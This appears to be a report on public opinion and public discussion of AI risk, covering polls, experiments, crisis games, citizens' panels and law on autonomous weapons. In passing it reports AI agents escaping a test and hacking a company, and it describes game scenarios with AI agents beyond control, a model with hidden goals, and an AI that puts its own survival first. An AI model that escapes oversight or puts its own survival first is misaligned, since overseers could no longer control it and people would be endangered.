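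That September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the Politico poll from the same month, 48 percent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31 percent wanted it to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that a pause was favored by 58 to 28 percent on the left and 44 to 40 percent on the right. Common Dreams reported that Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same event in Washington. Sanders proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

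So the theme can hold people's attention and reach Congress. But this doesn't refute the message test. The warnings came from insiders, one of whom had given up his job, and they followed a summer in which OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company. These were the kind of concrete events that Trippenbach and colleagues argue people respond to. Campaigners can't arrange such events, only refer to them. Worry about nearer harms was also growing. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report rising concern about AI among young Americans, including about job losses. If somebody repeated the test today, the message about jobs might well do best again.

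It is also unclear how much the new fear has changed what people do, since telling a pollster that you support a pause takes no effort. Few voters in Jain's poll treated AI as a priority, although that poll was taken in June, before the September warnings.

A small experiment suggests that people who read warnings about catastrophe don't dismiss them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about the catastrophic risks of AI and asked them similar questions before and after. After reading, people thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. Bayes factors favoured a real change by about 147,000 to 1 for the first question and 37 to 1 for the second. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change. Surprisingly, the result on losing control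 of AI was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues compared people only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their answers to match what they guessed the researchers expected. They also paid people $16.50 and excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, whereas people reading the news have no such incentive to finish an article. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event also raised their estimates of the risk after a talk, but they had chosen to attend. Getting people to listen to the warning may be harder than getting them to accept it.

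### Does talk of doomsday distract from present harms?

Many critics object to talk of extinction, even if it holds people's attention, because they think it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, academics complain that focusing on "long-term imagined risks" does those people a disservice. Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

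Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran in February 2024 (3,000 Americans), May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June (4,800 Americans). One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

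Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If reading about doomsday distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

Headlines about existential risk generally didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of its capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. The one result that suggested distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this just missed the usual threshold for significance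 (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Calculated from the published figures, the 95 percent interval for that difference is roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so any distraction of this kind is probably very small.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Strangely, they rated the impact of the two about equally. This may be because a ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one terrible thing is thousands of times worse than another. If people really thought the end of humanity would matter no more than widespread misinformation, this would be an extreme case of the numbing that Slovic describes.

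Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought shortly after reading headlines. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so institutions may have to choose between subjects even when their readers and voters don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, leaves open whether institutions face that choice over funding, expertise and regulation. Researchers could test this by counting hearings or grants over several years, although it would be hard to know what legislators would have discussed instead.

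The result also gives little evidence about whether hearing about immediate harms distracts people from existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument works only if people who have heard a lot about harms to jobs and children remain open to rules against catastrophe. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms, but the published analysis concentrates on the effects of the existential headlines.

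In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The philosopher Huw Price had reached the same view by arguing, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded and killed seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price suggests the airline rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone, so a critic who wants to set the subject aside should be at least that sure the technology won't.

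One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Price is not neutral, having co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, but the reply is sound if the estimates are at least somewhat reliable. It shows that specialists should keep studying the danger, but not that a campaigner with 30 seconds of a stranger's time should use them to talk about extinction.

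### Does it feed an arms race?

A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build and control one. It said the idea also helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The editorial warned that an arms race in military AI was already under way and could lead to catastrophic conflict. Despite its headline, it was partly a complaint that people seldom discuss this kind of doomsday.

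The most relevant survey gives the charge some support. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI, ranging from software that advises on non-lethal tasks to fully autonomous lethal weapons. The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of these uses, but found them more supportive. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity, since a country would not want only its enemies to have a dangerous technology.

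This is an association, and nobody in the survey read a warning about doomsday. People who take AI seriously may rate both its dangers and its military value highly. The risk questions were also about AI in general, not extinction. In all nine countries, fully autonomous killing was the use with the least support.

Most Americans in the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, despite their worries about it. But when people had to choose in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries, according to The Straits Times. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. These figures show little sign that the public's fear has weakened the case for regulation.

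However, the charge is mainly about governments and companies, since they, not the public, run an arms race. The evidence about them is thin and mixed. According to The Blaze, Trump rejected Sanders's proposed ban because he wanted America to lead the AI race, but leaders have also wanted to win technological races when nobody was talking about extinction. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI responded to the warnings of September 2026 by agreeing that development should be paced. If they meant it, they did the opposite of what the editorial predicted.

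The kind of danger people hear about probably affects whether they want to race. A minister who hears that AI will be immensely powerful will naturally want to get it first, but winning looks much less attractive if the minister hears that nobody will be able to control it, because the winner would die too. By this reasoning, talk of drone swarms is more likely to feed an arms race than talk of runaway superintelligence, since a swarm its owner can control is a useful weapon. Warnings about mistakes in nuclear early warning should be the least likely to feed one, because no country benefits from launching missiles in response to a software error.

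### Military AI as a present harm

Campaigners on military AI have less need to change the subject, because their subject already includes present harms, such as the deaths at the school in Minab and at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. They can begin with Minab and go on to nuclear war without hiding anything, since in both cases people could act on bad information that the process gave them too little time to check. The objection that it is dishonest to talk about nearer harms instead of extinction therefore mostly doesn't apply to them.

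But harms that are already happening aren't necessarily close to the people hearing about them. Trippenbach and colleagues say the message about children works because parents can imagine losing their own child. An American parent can easily imagine a chatbot on a teenager's phone, but not a missile hitting the local school. Most of the people killed with military AI so far lived far from the voters who could restrain the armies using it. The message test also didn't cover military AI very well. Its nearest theme was weapons of mass destruction, which usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, not targeting software.

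A better audience may be the group that Trippenbach and colleagues call World Guardians, an estimated 31 million people across the five countries they surveyed. They tend to be older and better off, and to follow the news, vote and sign petitions. They worry more about the wider world than about their own jobs, and 57 percent are concerned about AI making decisions in war.

Rules about nearer harms are much less likely to prevent catastrophes from military AI than from AI in general. Governments usually exempt armies from civilian AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Safety tests for chatbots could still help a little, because the Pentagon also uses commercial models such as Claude, but they would not have corrected the database entry for the school in Minab. A campaign about jobs and children could succeed completely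 without changing how armies use AI in drone swarms or nuclear command.

Talking about nearer harms, such as job losses, might still change how people feel about military AI. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the best predictor of support for military uses was whether people thought AI was beneficial in general. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. So someone who loses a job to AI might become less willing to see their army rely on it. But people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, so a campaign's effect could depend on whether it makes AI seem useless or dangerous. The survey's findings are only correlations, and Ipsos carried it out in January 2026, a month before the war with Iran began.

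## Discussion in person: public events, scenario exercises and citizens' panels

A leaflet or a headline gets a few seconds of attention, and readers can't question it. People who meet in person can ask what a speaker means by extinction, or object that a chatbot has no reason to kill anyone. Organisers have tried three formats. At a public event, people hear a speaker make a case and then question it. In a scenario exercise, they take roles such as president or head of an AI company and play out a crisis. On a citizens' panel, people chosen by lot spend several days studying and discussing a subject, then make recommendations.

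Each format could help with a different cause of silence. People at a well-attended public event can see that others take the subject seriously, which helps if they had thought that few did. A scenario exercise lets people discuss a catastrophe without admitting that it frightens them, because their role, such as president, requires them to discuss it. A citizens' panel suits people who keep quiet because they feel ignorant, since it gives them time to learn and experts to ask. It is also the only format that invites people who haven't shown any interest, although they can decline.

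### The Harvard event

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

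*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of anonymous surveys that Kestin and Soares gave the audience before and after the event. They matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if the companies developing it went largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the ranges they chose.

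The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose further, from 50 to 70 percent, but with these ranges it could only jump from one midpoint to another. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down, with newcomers moving most.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
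| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. If the event had made no difference, the 35 people who changed their answers should have been about as likely to move down as up, but 29 moved up and six moved down. That split is about 3,700 times more probable if each person had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up than if each had an even chance. The ratio slightly overstates the evidence for an effect, because 29 in 35 is the chance that best fits the data, but even a much smaller ratio would be convincing.

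The result for experts is much weaker. Only two of them moved, and if each had moved at random, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. They also classified themselves as experts. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just heard many new arguments might have underestimated how much they had known before it. That would make newcomers seem easier to move than they are.

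The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree but don't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. Soares was also judging the effect of his own talk, although he and Kestin acknowledge most of the study's limits.

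The audience was also very unlike the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a poll that year and only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question about probability in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5 percent. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not avoiding the subject. The event suggests that frank talk of extinction doesn't put such people off, but it can't show how someone who had scrolled past the invitation would react. The audience survey also didn't cover military AI, or whether anyone talked afterwards about what they had heard.

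### Playing out a crisis

People can take part in a scenario exercise without believing the danger is real, because they only have to act as though it were. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the research organisation RAND ran four times. Ten to 16 people play the most senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation.

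In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit the United States and nobody is sure who is behind it. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president. The second turn is set about a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computer networks for unknown reasons, and they can control robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The players have to advise the president again.

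Players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put great weight on quickly finding out who was responsible. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread this far, so they asked for backup systems and a plan made in advance. The first turn is the most relevant to military AI because it puts players in the position of a government that may have to retaliate before it knows whom to retaliate against. People probably grasp that problem more easily by arguing about it for an hour than by reading a warning about escalation.

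The best-known game of this kind grew out of *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published the story on April 3, 2025, according to SHRM, an association for human resources managers. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to build better AI, which becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, development goes terribly for humanity. In the other, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, does not share its makers' goals, and shuts it down.

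With two endings, readers can argue about which decision made the difference and who would really have to make it. The dates and details also let people say exactly where they think the story is wrong. The authors' own organisation, AI Futures Project, has done so in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind it because by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead.

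In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, an AI researcher, describes a game in which the players decide the ending. A dozen people took part around a conference table. One played the US president, another the chief of staff, and a third represented everybody who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. At the start, Adler rolled dice to decide what the AI valued, and the result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

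People who think AI will be friendly and people who think it will be hostile can play the same game, because the dice decide which it is. But the rules fix how fast AI improves, so a player who expects slow progress can't act on that belief, whereas at a lecture they could object. Players may therefore absorb the designers' assumptions without examining them. The assumptions can change between sessions, though. An announcement on the events website Meetup for a session in Munich sets the opening in April 2027, while the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts in January 2028.

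The strong claim in Adler's title is about one person, who already worked on AI. In an older game, Intelligence Rising, players act for governments and AI companies that are racing each other. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early account that draws lessons from 30 sessions, lists education and raising awareness among the things role-play can do. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe the later version as a way for participants to explore the future of AI. Nobody seems to have surveyed players before and after any of these games and published the results, or compared players with people who didn't play. This is understandable for RAND, because its exercise was meant to find gaps in the government's planning, and notetakers recorded what players said about those gaps.

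Most players so far have been specialists. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, drew on ten sessions about a virus designed with AI. The 119 players were senior officials, analysts and other experts. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

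*Rehearsing the Future*, an essay in favour of such exercises, argues that they bring a tool used by armies and policy elites into classrooms and nonprofits. The Munich session was open to anyone, but it was advertised as a chance to spend time with "cool nerds", which is unlikely to attract many people who find the subject intimidating.

Even if a game draws in ordinary people, the sense of efficacy it gives them may not last. A truck driver who plays the president can order the country's defences to shut down every infected network, but he loses that power when the game ends two hours later. An official who plays the same game returns to an office where somebody could write the missing plan, so exercises may suit officials better than the public.

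### What citizens' panels have said about AI

The most carefully designed format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the procedure. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, then give them balanced background materials that experts have checked. Participants discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, the organisers ask the same poll questions again. Average opinions often change substantially, participants know more at the end, and on complex policy questions people with opposing politics can move closer together. A citizens' assembly or jury works similarly, except that its members have to agree on a text.

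In 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government organised one of the few citizens' panels on AI that took a position on weapons. The organisers sent 16,200 letters to random addresses, half of them to people in poorer circumstances, who are usually less likely to take part. The Belgian presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), counts 1,170 positive replies, or 7.2 percent. (The foreign ministry's website gives 1,070, which doesn't match that percentage.) The organisers drew 60 people from those who had replied positively, balancing age, sex, language, region and background. Each received 320 euros, and parents of young children got free childcare. Only three people dropped out.

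The panel met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. The organisers left out an opening lecture on what AI is and which problems it causes because they thought it would impose a frame. Instead, participants tried 15 applications of AI, in fields including defence and health, and wrote down their questions. Experts from universities, business and government responded to them, and the citizens chose the subjects for the remaining sessions. The citizens had no time to cover every use of AI in detail, so their chapter on human control concentrated on medicine and defence.

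The panel wrote that humans must keep ultimate responsibility in war, but its text is less strict than the government's summary. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, reported that the panel wanted a human involved in every decision, especially decisions to bomb targets. The citizens wrote, "We can accept the idea of a decision by a machine", provided that people had a part in the input and checked the data the machine used. They also thought AI might spare civilians by hitting targets more accurately, and that a machine without emotions might sometimes decide to stay out of a conflict.

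That last hope seems naive, since governments decide whether to enter a war. But the condition about data was shrewd. Two years later, an outdated database record put the school in Minab on an American target list, and the people who approved the strike did not catch the error. Somebody who checked the data might have prevented the strike, but a rule that only required a human to make the final decision would not have. The citizens arrived at their condition after a few days of discussion, without any technical training.

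One member abstained on the chapter about human control. He agreed with it but felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate. He still felt this way after three weekends of patient explanation, which suggests how strong the feeling may be in people who have had no explanation.

Officials thanked the panel but promised little. The prime minister said the results could inform EU policies, and a vice-president of the European Commission said the panel set an important precedent, according to Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. A Commission official told the citizens that their report would be useful to the next Commission. None of these responses dealt with weapons. The panel came too late to influence the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had already agreed on it. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, told the citizens that the act already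 contained some of their ideas, and named education as a new one.

A Swiss assembly in November 2025 used a similar procedure but said nothing specific about weapons. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery. The 40 wrote 20 proposals on subjects such as a federal AI office, retraining for people who lose their jobs, and a label for work made by humans. The closest they came to military AI was a general request in the preamble to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

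A likely reason the Swiss assembly left out weapons is that nobody raised the subject. The Belgians saw a demonstration of AI in defence on their first day, whereas the Swiss began with a lecture on the history and workings of AI and a discussion with two members of parliament about data security and regulation. Fear alone can't explain the omission, because 63 percent of the 734 questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the assembly did propose a task force against cybercrime. Two panels are too few to be sure, but the contrast between them fits the idea that people will discuss military AI once somebody raises it.

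The organisers of other panels in the past few years chose civilian uses of AI as their subject. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 Americans, and another 52 people from Colorado, about a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). An Irish jury of 24 people spent 12 weeks on AI in healthcare (Saintraint, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, 2025). A German jury gave the science minister of Baden-Württemberg nine recommendations on publicly funded AI research (*Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research*, 2025).

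*UK public attitudes to national security data processing* came closer to military matters, though it is about analysing data rather than attacking targets. It combines a citizens' panel with a survey of more than 3,000 adults, and finds strong support for letting security agencies process data automatically, though less among young adults. No panel seems to have made autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation or human extinction its main subject.

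Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a peace group's version of a citizens' assembly, a series of five weekly discussions that Project Save the World began in late October 2025. Members signed up and promised to study at home before each meeting, and the group published the last session as a video. The article notes that a citizens' assembly should ideally choose its members by lot. These participants had joined a peace group and volunteered to study for the discussions, so they were probably talking about these issues already.

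### Persuading or informing?

A sceptic could call all of these events a polite form of campaigning, and the charge fits the Harvard event fairly well. Kestin raised objections, but Soares answered each one, and nobody on stage was there to defend the other side. Kestin and Soares suggest that people were genuinely updating their beliefs, because those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. But people misled by a one-sided argument become more confident too. A test of knowledge would be better evidence. For example, the survey could have tested whether more people could state the best argument against Soares's view after the event than before it.

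Panels can also be one-sided, though less obviously. In Belgium, average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Swiss participants also thought better of AI by the end. The Harvard audience left more worried and the two panels left more relaxed, so discussion in person probably doesn't push people in one direction. The content of the events probably mattered more. Soares talked about extinction, while the Belgians spent their first afternoon trying out 15 AI applications, which could have made them more trusting.

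The Swiss organisers had an interest in the outcome, too. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university that does AI research, helped to pay for the assembly, and a professor from the centre gave the introductory lecture. One of the 20 proposals was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL given as an example. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but people who have heard mainly from one institution can't easily notice what it left out.

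Control groups solve part of this problem. Suppose the Belgian organisers had also surveyed 60 similar people who stayed at home, and those people's worry had fallen from 3.5 to 3.2 over the same three months because AI was becoming more familiar. The panel would then account for only 0.4 points of its members' 0.7-point fall. Stanford's organisers did recruit control groups, with 273 people for the national poll and 67 for Colorado. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) covers three online deliberative polls, one of which had no control group, so the researchers could not compare its changes in opinion with what would have happened anyway.

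The news could hardly have changed during the hour at Harvard, so a control group there would have been useful for testing the speaker's influence instead. Half the audience could have heard a talk of the same length by a researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely. If both halves had moved towards their speaker's view, the safest conclusion would be that audiences tend to believe whichever speaker they hear.

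A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not whether it misled them, so deliberative polls also need balanced materials and experts who disagree. Balance is hard to define when experts disagree as widely as they do about extinction. If Soares and a researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent get equal time, listeners may think the profession is evenly split between their views. If organizers instead divide the time by how many researchers hold each view, an unusual view that happens to be right may get only a few minutes.

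Whoever writes the questions has influence too. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises deliberative polls because participants can only choose among options that somebody else picked. For example, a panel asked to decide how closely humans should supervise autonomous weapons can't easily answer that nobody should build them. The Belgian and Swiss organisers avoided this problem by letting citizens set much of the agenda, but this also allowed the Swiss assembly to spend four days without discussing weapons. For military AI, it may be better for organisers to fix the subject and let participants propose the options.

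Panels are small and expensive, so they can do little about public silence unless other people hear of them. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI for Britain, which might attract more attention than a single panel. The Belgian citizens wrote that they were surprised how little interest their country's media had shown. Some of them did talk to others about the panel. Samuel, one of the 60, told the foreign ministry that he often had to explain to his friends what a citizens' panel was, but he didn't say whether they also discussed the bombing of targets.

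## Public conscience and the treaty talks

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a legal reason to care what ordinary people think. A clause in the laws of war names "public conscience" as a source of protection where no treaty applies, and campaigners argue that killing by machine offends it. If the campaigners are right, public unease about these weapons has some standing in the Geneva talks once someone has found out about it, even if people never mention it to their friends.

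### The Martens clause

The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Delegates could not agree on how an occupying army should treat civilians who took up arms against it, and small countries such as Belgium feared that occupiers would take any gap in the treaty as permission. Under Martens's compromise, the question stayed open, but international law would still protect people in cases the treaty did not cover. In the modern wording, from 1977, that law comes from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble of the CCW repeats the clause almost exactly, so the states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva have already accepted it.

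Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On the narrowest reading, it means only that a weapon is not automatically lawful because no treaty bans it. Other lawyers think governments and judges should also use humanity and public conscience to interpret existing rules when their meaning is unclear. On the broadest reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is illegal for that reason alone.

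The International Court of Justice considered the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the clause had lost its purpose because states had since written the fuller code the delegates of 1899 were waiting for. Britain replied that the clause did not by itself make any weapon illegal. The court called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The use of nuclear weapons would horrify most people, and the court still did not rule it out completely, so the broadest reading of the clause probably goes too far.

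Human Rights Watch's 2018 report *Heed the Call* argued more carefully that governments should judge new weapons against the clause, and that fully autonomous weapons fail. It said these weapons offend the principles of humanity because a machine cannot feel compassion or respect the dignity of the person it kills. It cited polls, and statements by scientists, religious leaders and governments, as evidence that the weapons also offend the public conscience. It proposed a new treaty. On this view the clause gives states a reason to ban the weapons, but they still have to negotiate the ban. The 1997 treaty against landmines is a partial precedent, since its preamble stresses the role of public conscience and cites the worldwide call for a ban as evidence of it.

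Polls are a risky way to measure conscience, though. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported an experiment in which a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers. No disarmament campaigner would accept that this approval made the strike lawful. Campaigners could reply that conscience means what people judge to be right after reflection, whatever they first tell a pollster. That seems a better definition, but it leaves campaigners with much less evidence, some of it awkward for them. For example, after three weekends of discussion, the Belgian citizens' panel was willing to accept a machine's decision in war on certain conditions.

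### How many people object

Campaigners most often cite polls by the research firm Ipsos. It told people that autonomous weapons, unlike current drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In January 2017, 56 percent of people across 23 countries were opposed. Ipsos repeated the question for the campaign in December 2018, when 61 percent were opposed across 26 countries, and again at the end of 2020. Of the roughly 19,000 people polled in 28 countries in 2020, 62 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favour and the rest were unsure. India was the clearest exception, with more supporters than opponents.

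The list of countries changed each time, so the rise from 56 to 62 percent may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The polls were also online, and in countries such as India and China online polls mostly reach people who are richer and more urban than average. But opposition was well ahead of support in most of the countries, and a flaw in a few samples could not explain that.

More recent American polls show that the size of the majority depends on what people are rejecting. The advocacy group ARI commissioned its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Morning Consult, which asked 2,200 adults two questions about lethal force a week after the strike on the school in Minab. Later in March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults by telephone about choosing targets.

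| Poll in 2026 | What people were asked | Wanted a human role, or opposed the AI use | Took the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% | no figure |
| ARI, March | Should decisions about lethal force involve "meaningful human judgment"? | 75% | 11% |
| ARI, March | Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life in war? | 57% | 29% |
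| Quinnipiac, March | Should the military use AI to select military targets? | 51% | 36% |

The same people answered both ARI questions. Since 75 and 29 percent add up to 104, at least 4 percent of them wanted human judgement in every decision to kill and also thought that weapons should sometimes decide alone. That group is small, but the fall from 75 to 57 percent suggests that many others agreed with an attractive principle without thinking much about what it rules out.

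Quinnipiac's question is the hardest to interpret. Software that "selects" a target could control a drone that attacks whatever it finds, or it could be a program like Maven that gives an officer a list of targets. The proposed treaties would cover the drone but mostly not the list. Answers differed widely by age. Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, opposed using software to select targets by 69 to 24 percent, while people born before 1946 supported it by 47 to 32 percent.

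Opposition may have grown since then. The Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted just after the November midterms, found Americans increasingly sceptical of AI in the armed forces, according to *Jumătate dintre tineri cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA* (Vlădescu, 2026). Majorities still wanted to expand arms production and modernise the nuclear arsenal, so the scepticism did not extend to weapons in general. But the share with a great deal of trust in the military was the lowest since the survey began, so some of the new scepticism about military AI may reflect distrust of the people who would use it.

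### What changes people's minds

The polls mostly describe the weapons without mentioning their possible advantages. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2016 that this made the opposition look firmer than it was. In his experiments, randomly chosen groups of Americans read about the weapons in different circumstances. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that nobody should be too confident about public opinion on a technology people hardly know, and that the appeal to public conscience was therefore weaker than campaigners supposed.

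His results count against the claim that the public has already made up its mind. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people object morally, because someone can think it wrong for a machine to kill and still accept it to save a soldier's life. His experiments also presented it as fact that the weapons would save troops. In a real debate, people would dispute that, and an opponent would argue that the same weapons might start a war.

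In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) used a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans to test which of three objections to autonomous weapons matters most. The objections were that the weapons might have more accidents than weapons people operate, that nobody would clearly be responsible when something went wrong, and that it violates human dignity for a machine to decide that a person should die. Accidents mattered most, with attitudes depending significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. They found limited evidence that people who cared about dignity were more opposed.

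Ipsos got a different answer in 2018, when it asked opponents for their reasons. Two thirds said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 percent said they would be unaccountable. But people chose these reasons from a list, which made it easy to pick the most principled one. An experiment that varies the facts and tests whether opinions change gives better evidence of what those opinions are based on.

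This matters for a campaign that relies on public opinion. If most people object to autonomous weapons because the weapons make errors, their opposition could disappear within a few years as engineers reduce those errors. Objections based on dignity or mass killing would survive. A drone swarm that never made a mistake would be even more useful to somebody who wanted to wipe out an ethnic group. But the surveys asked about weapons in ordinary wars, not about the possibilities that make military AI potentially catastrophic. They did not ask whether people would still accept an accurate weapon if one person could use a hundred thousand of them at once, or if two armies' weapons might escalate a crisis before anyone could intervene.

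### "They will build them anyway"

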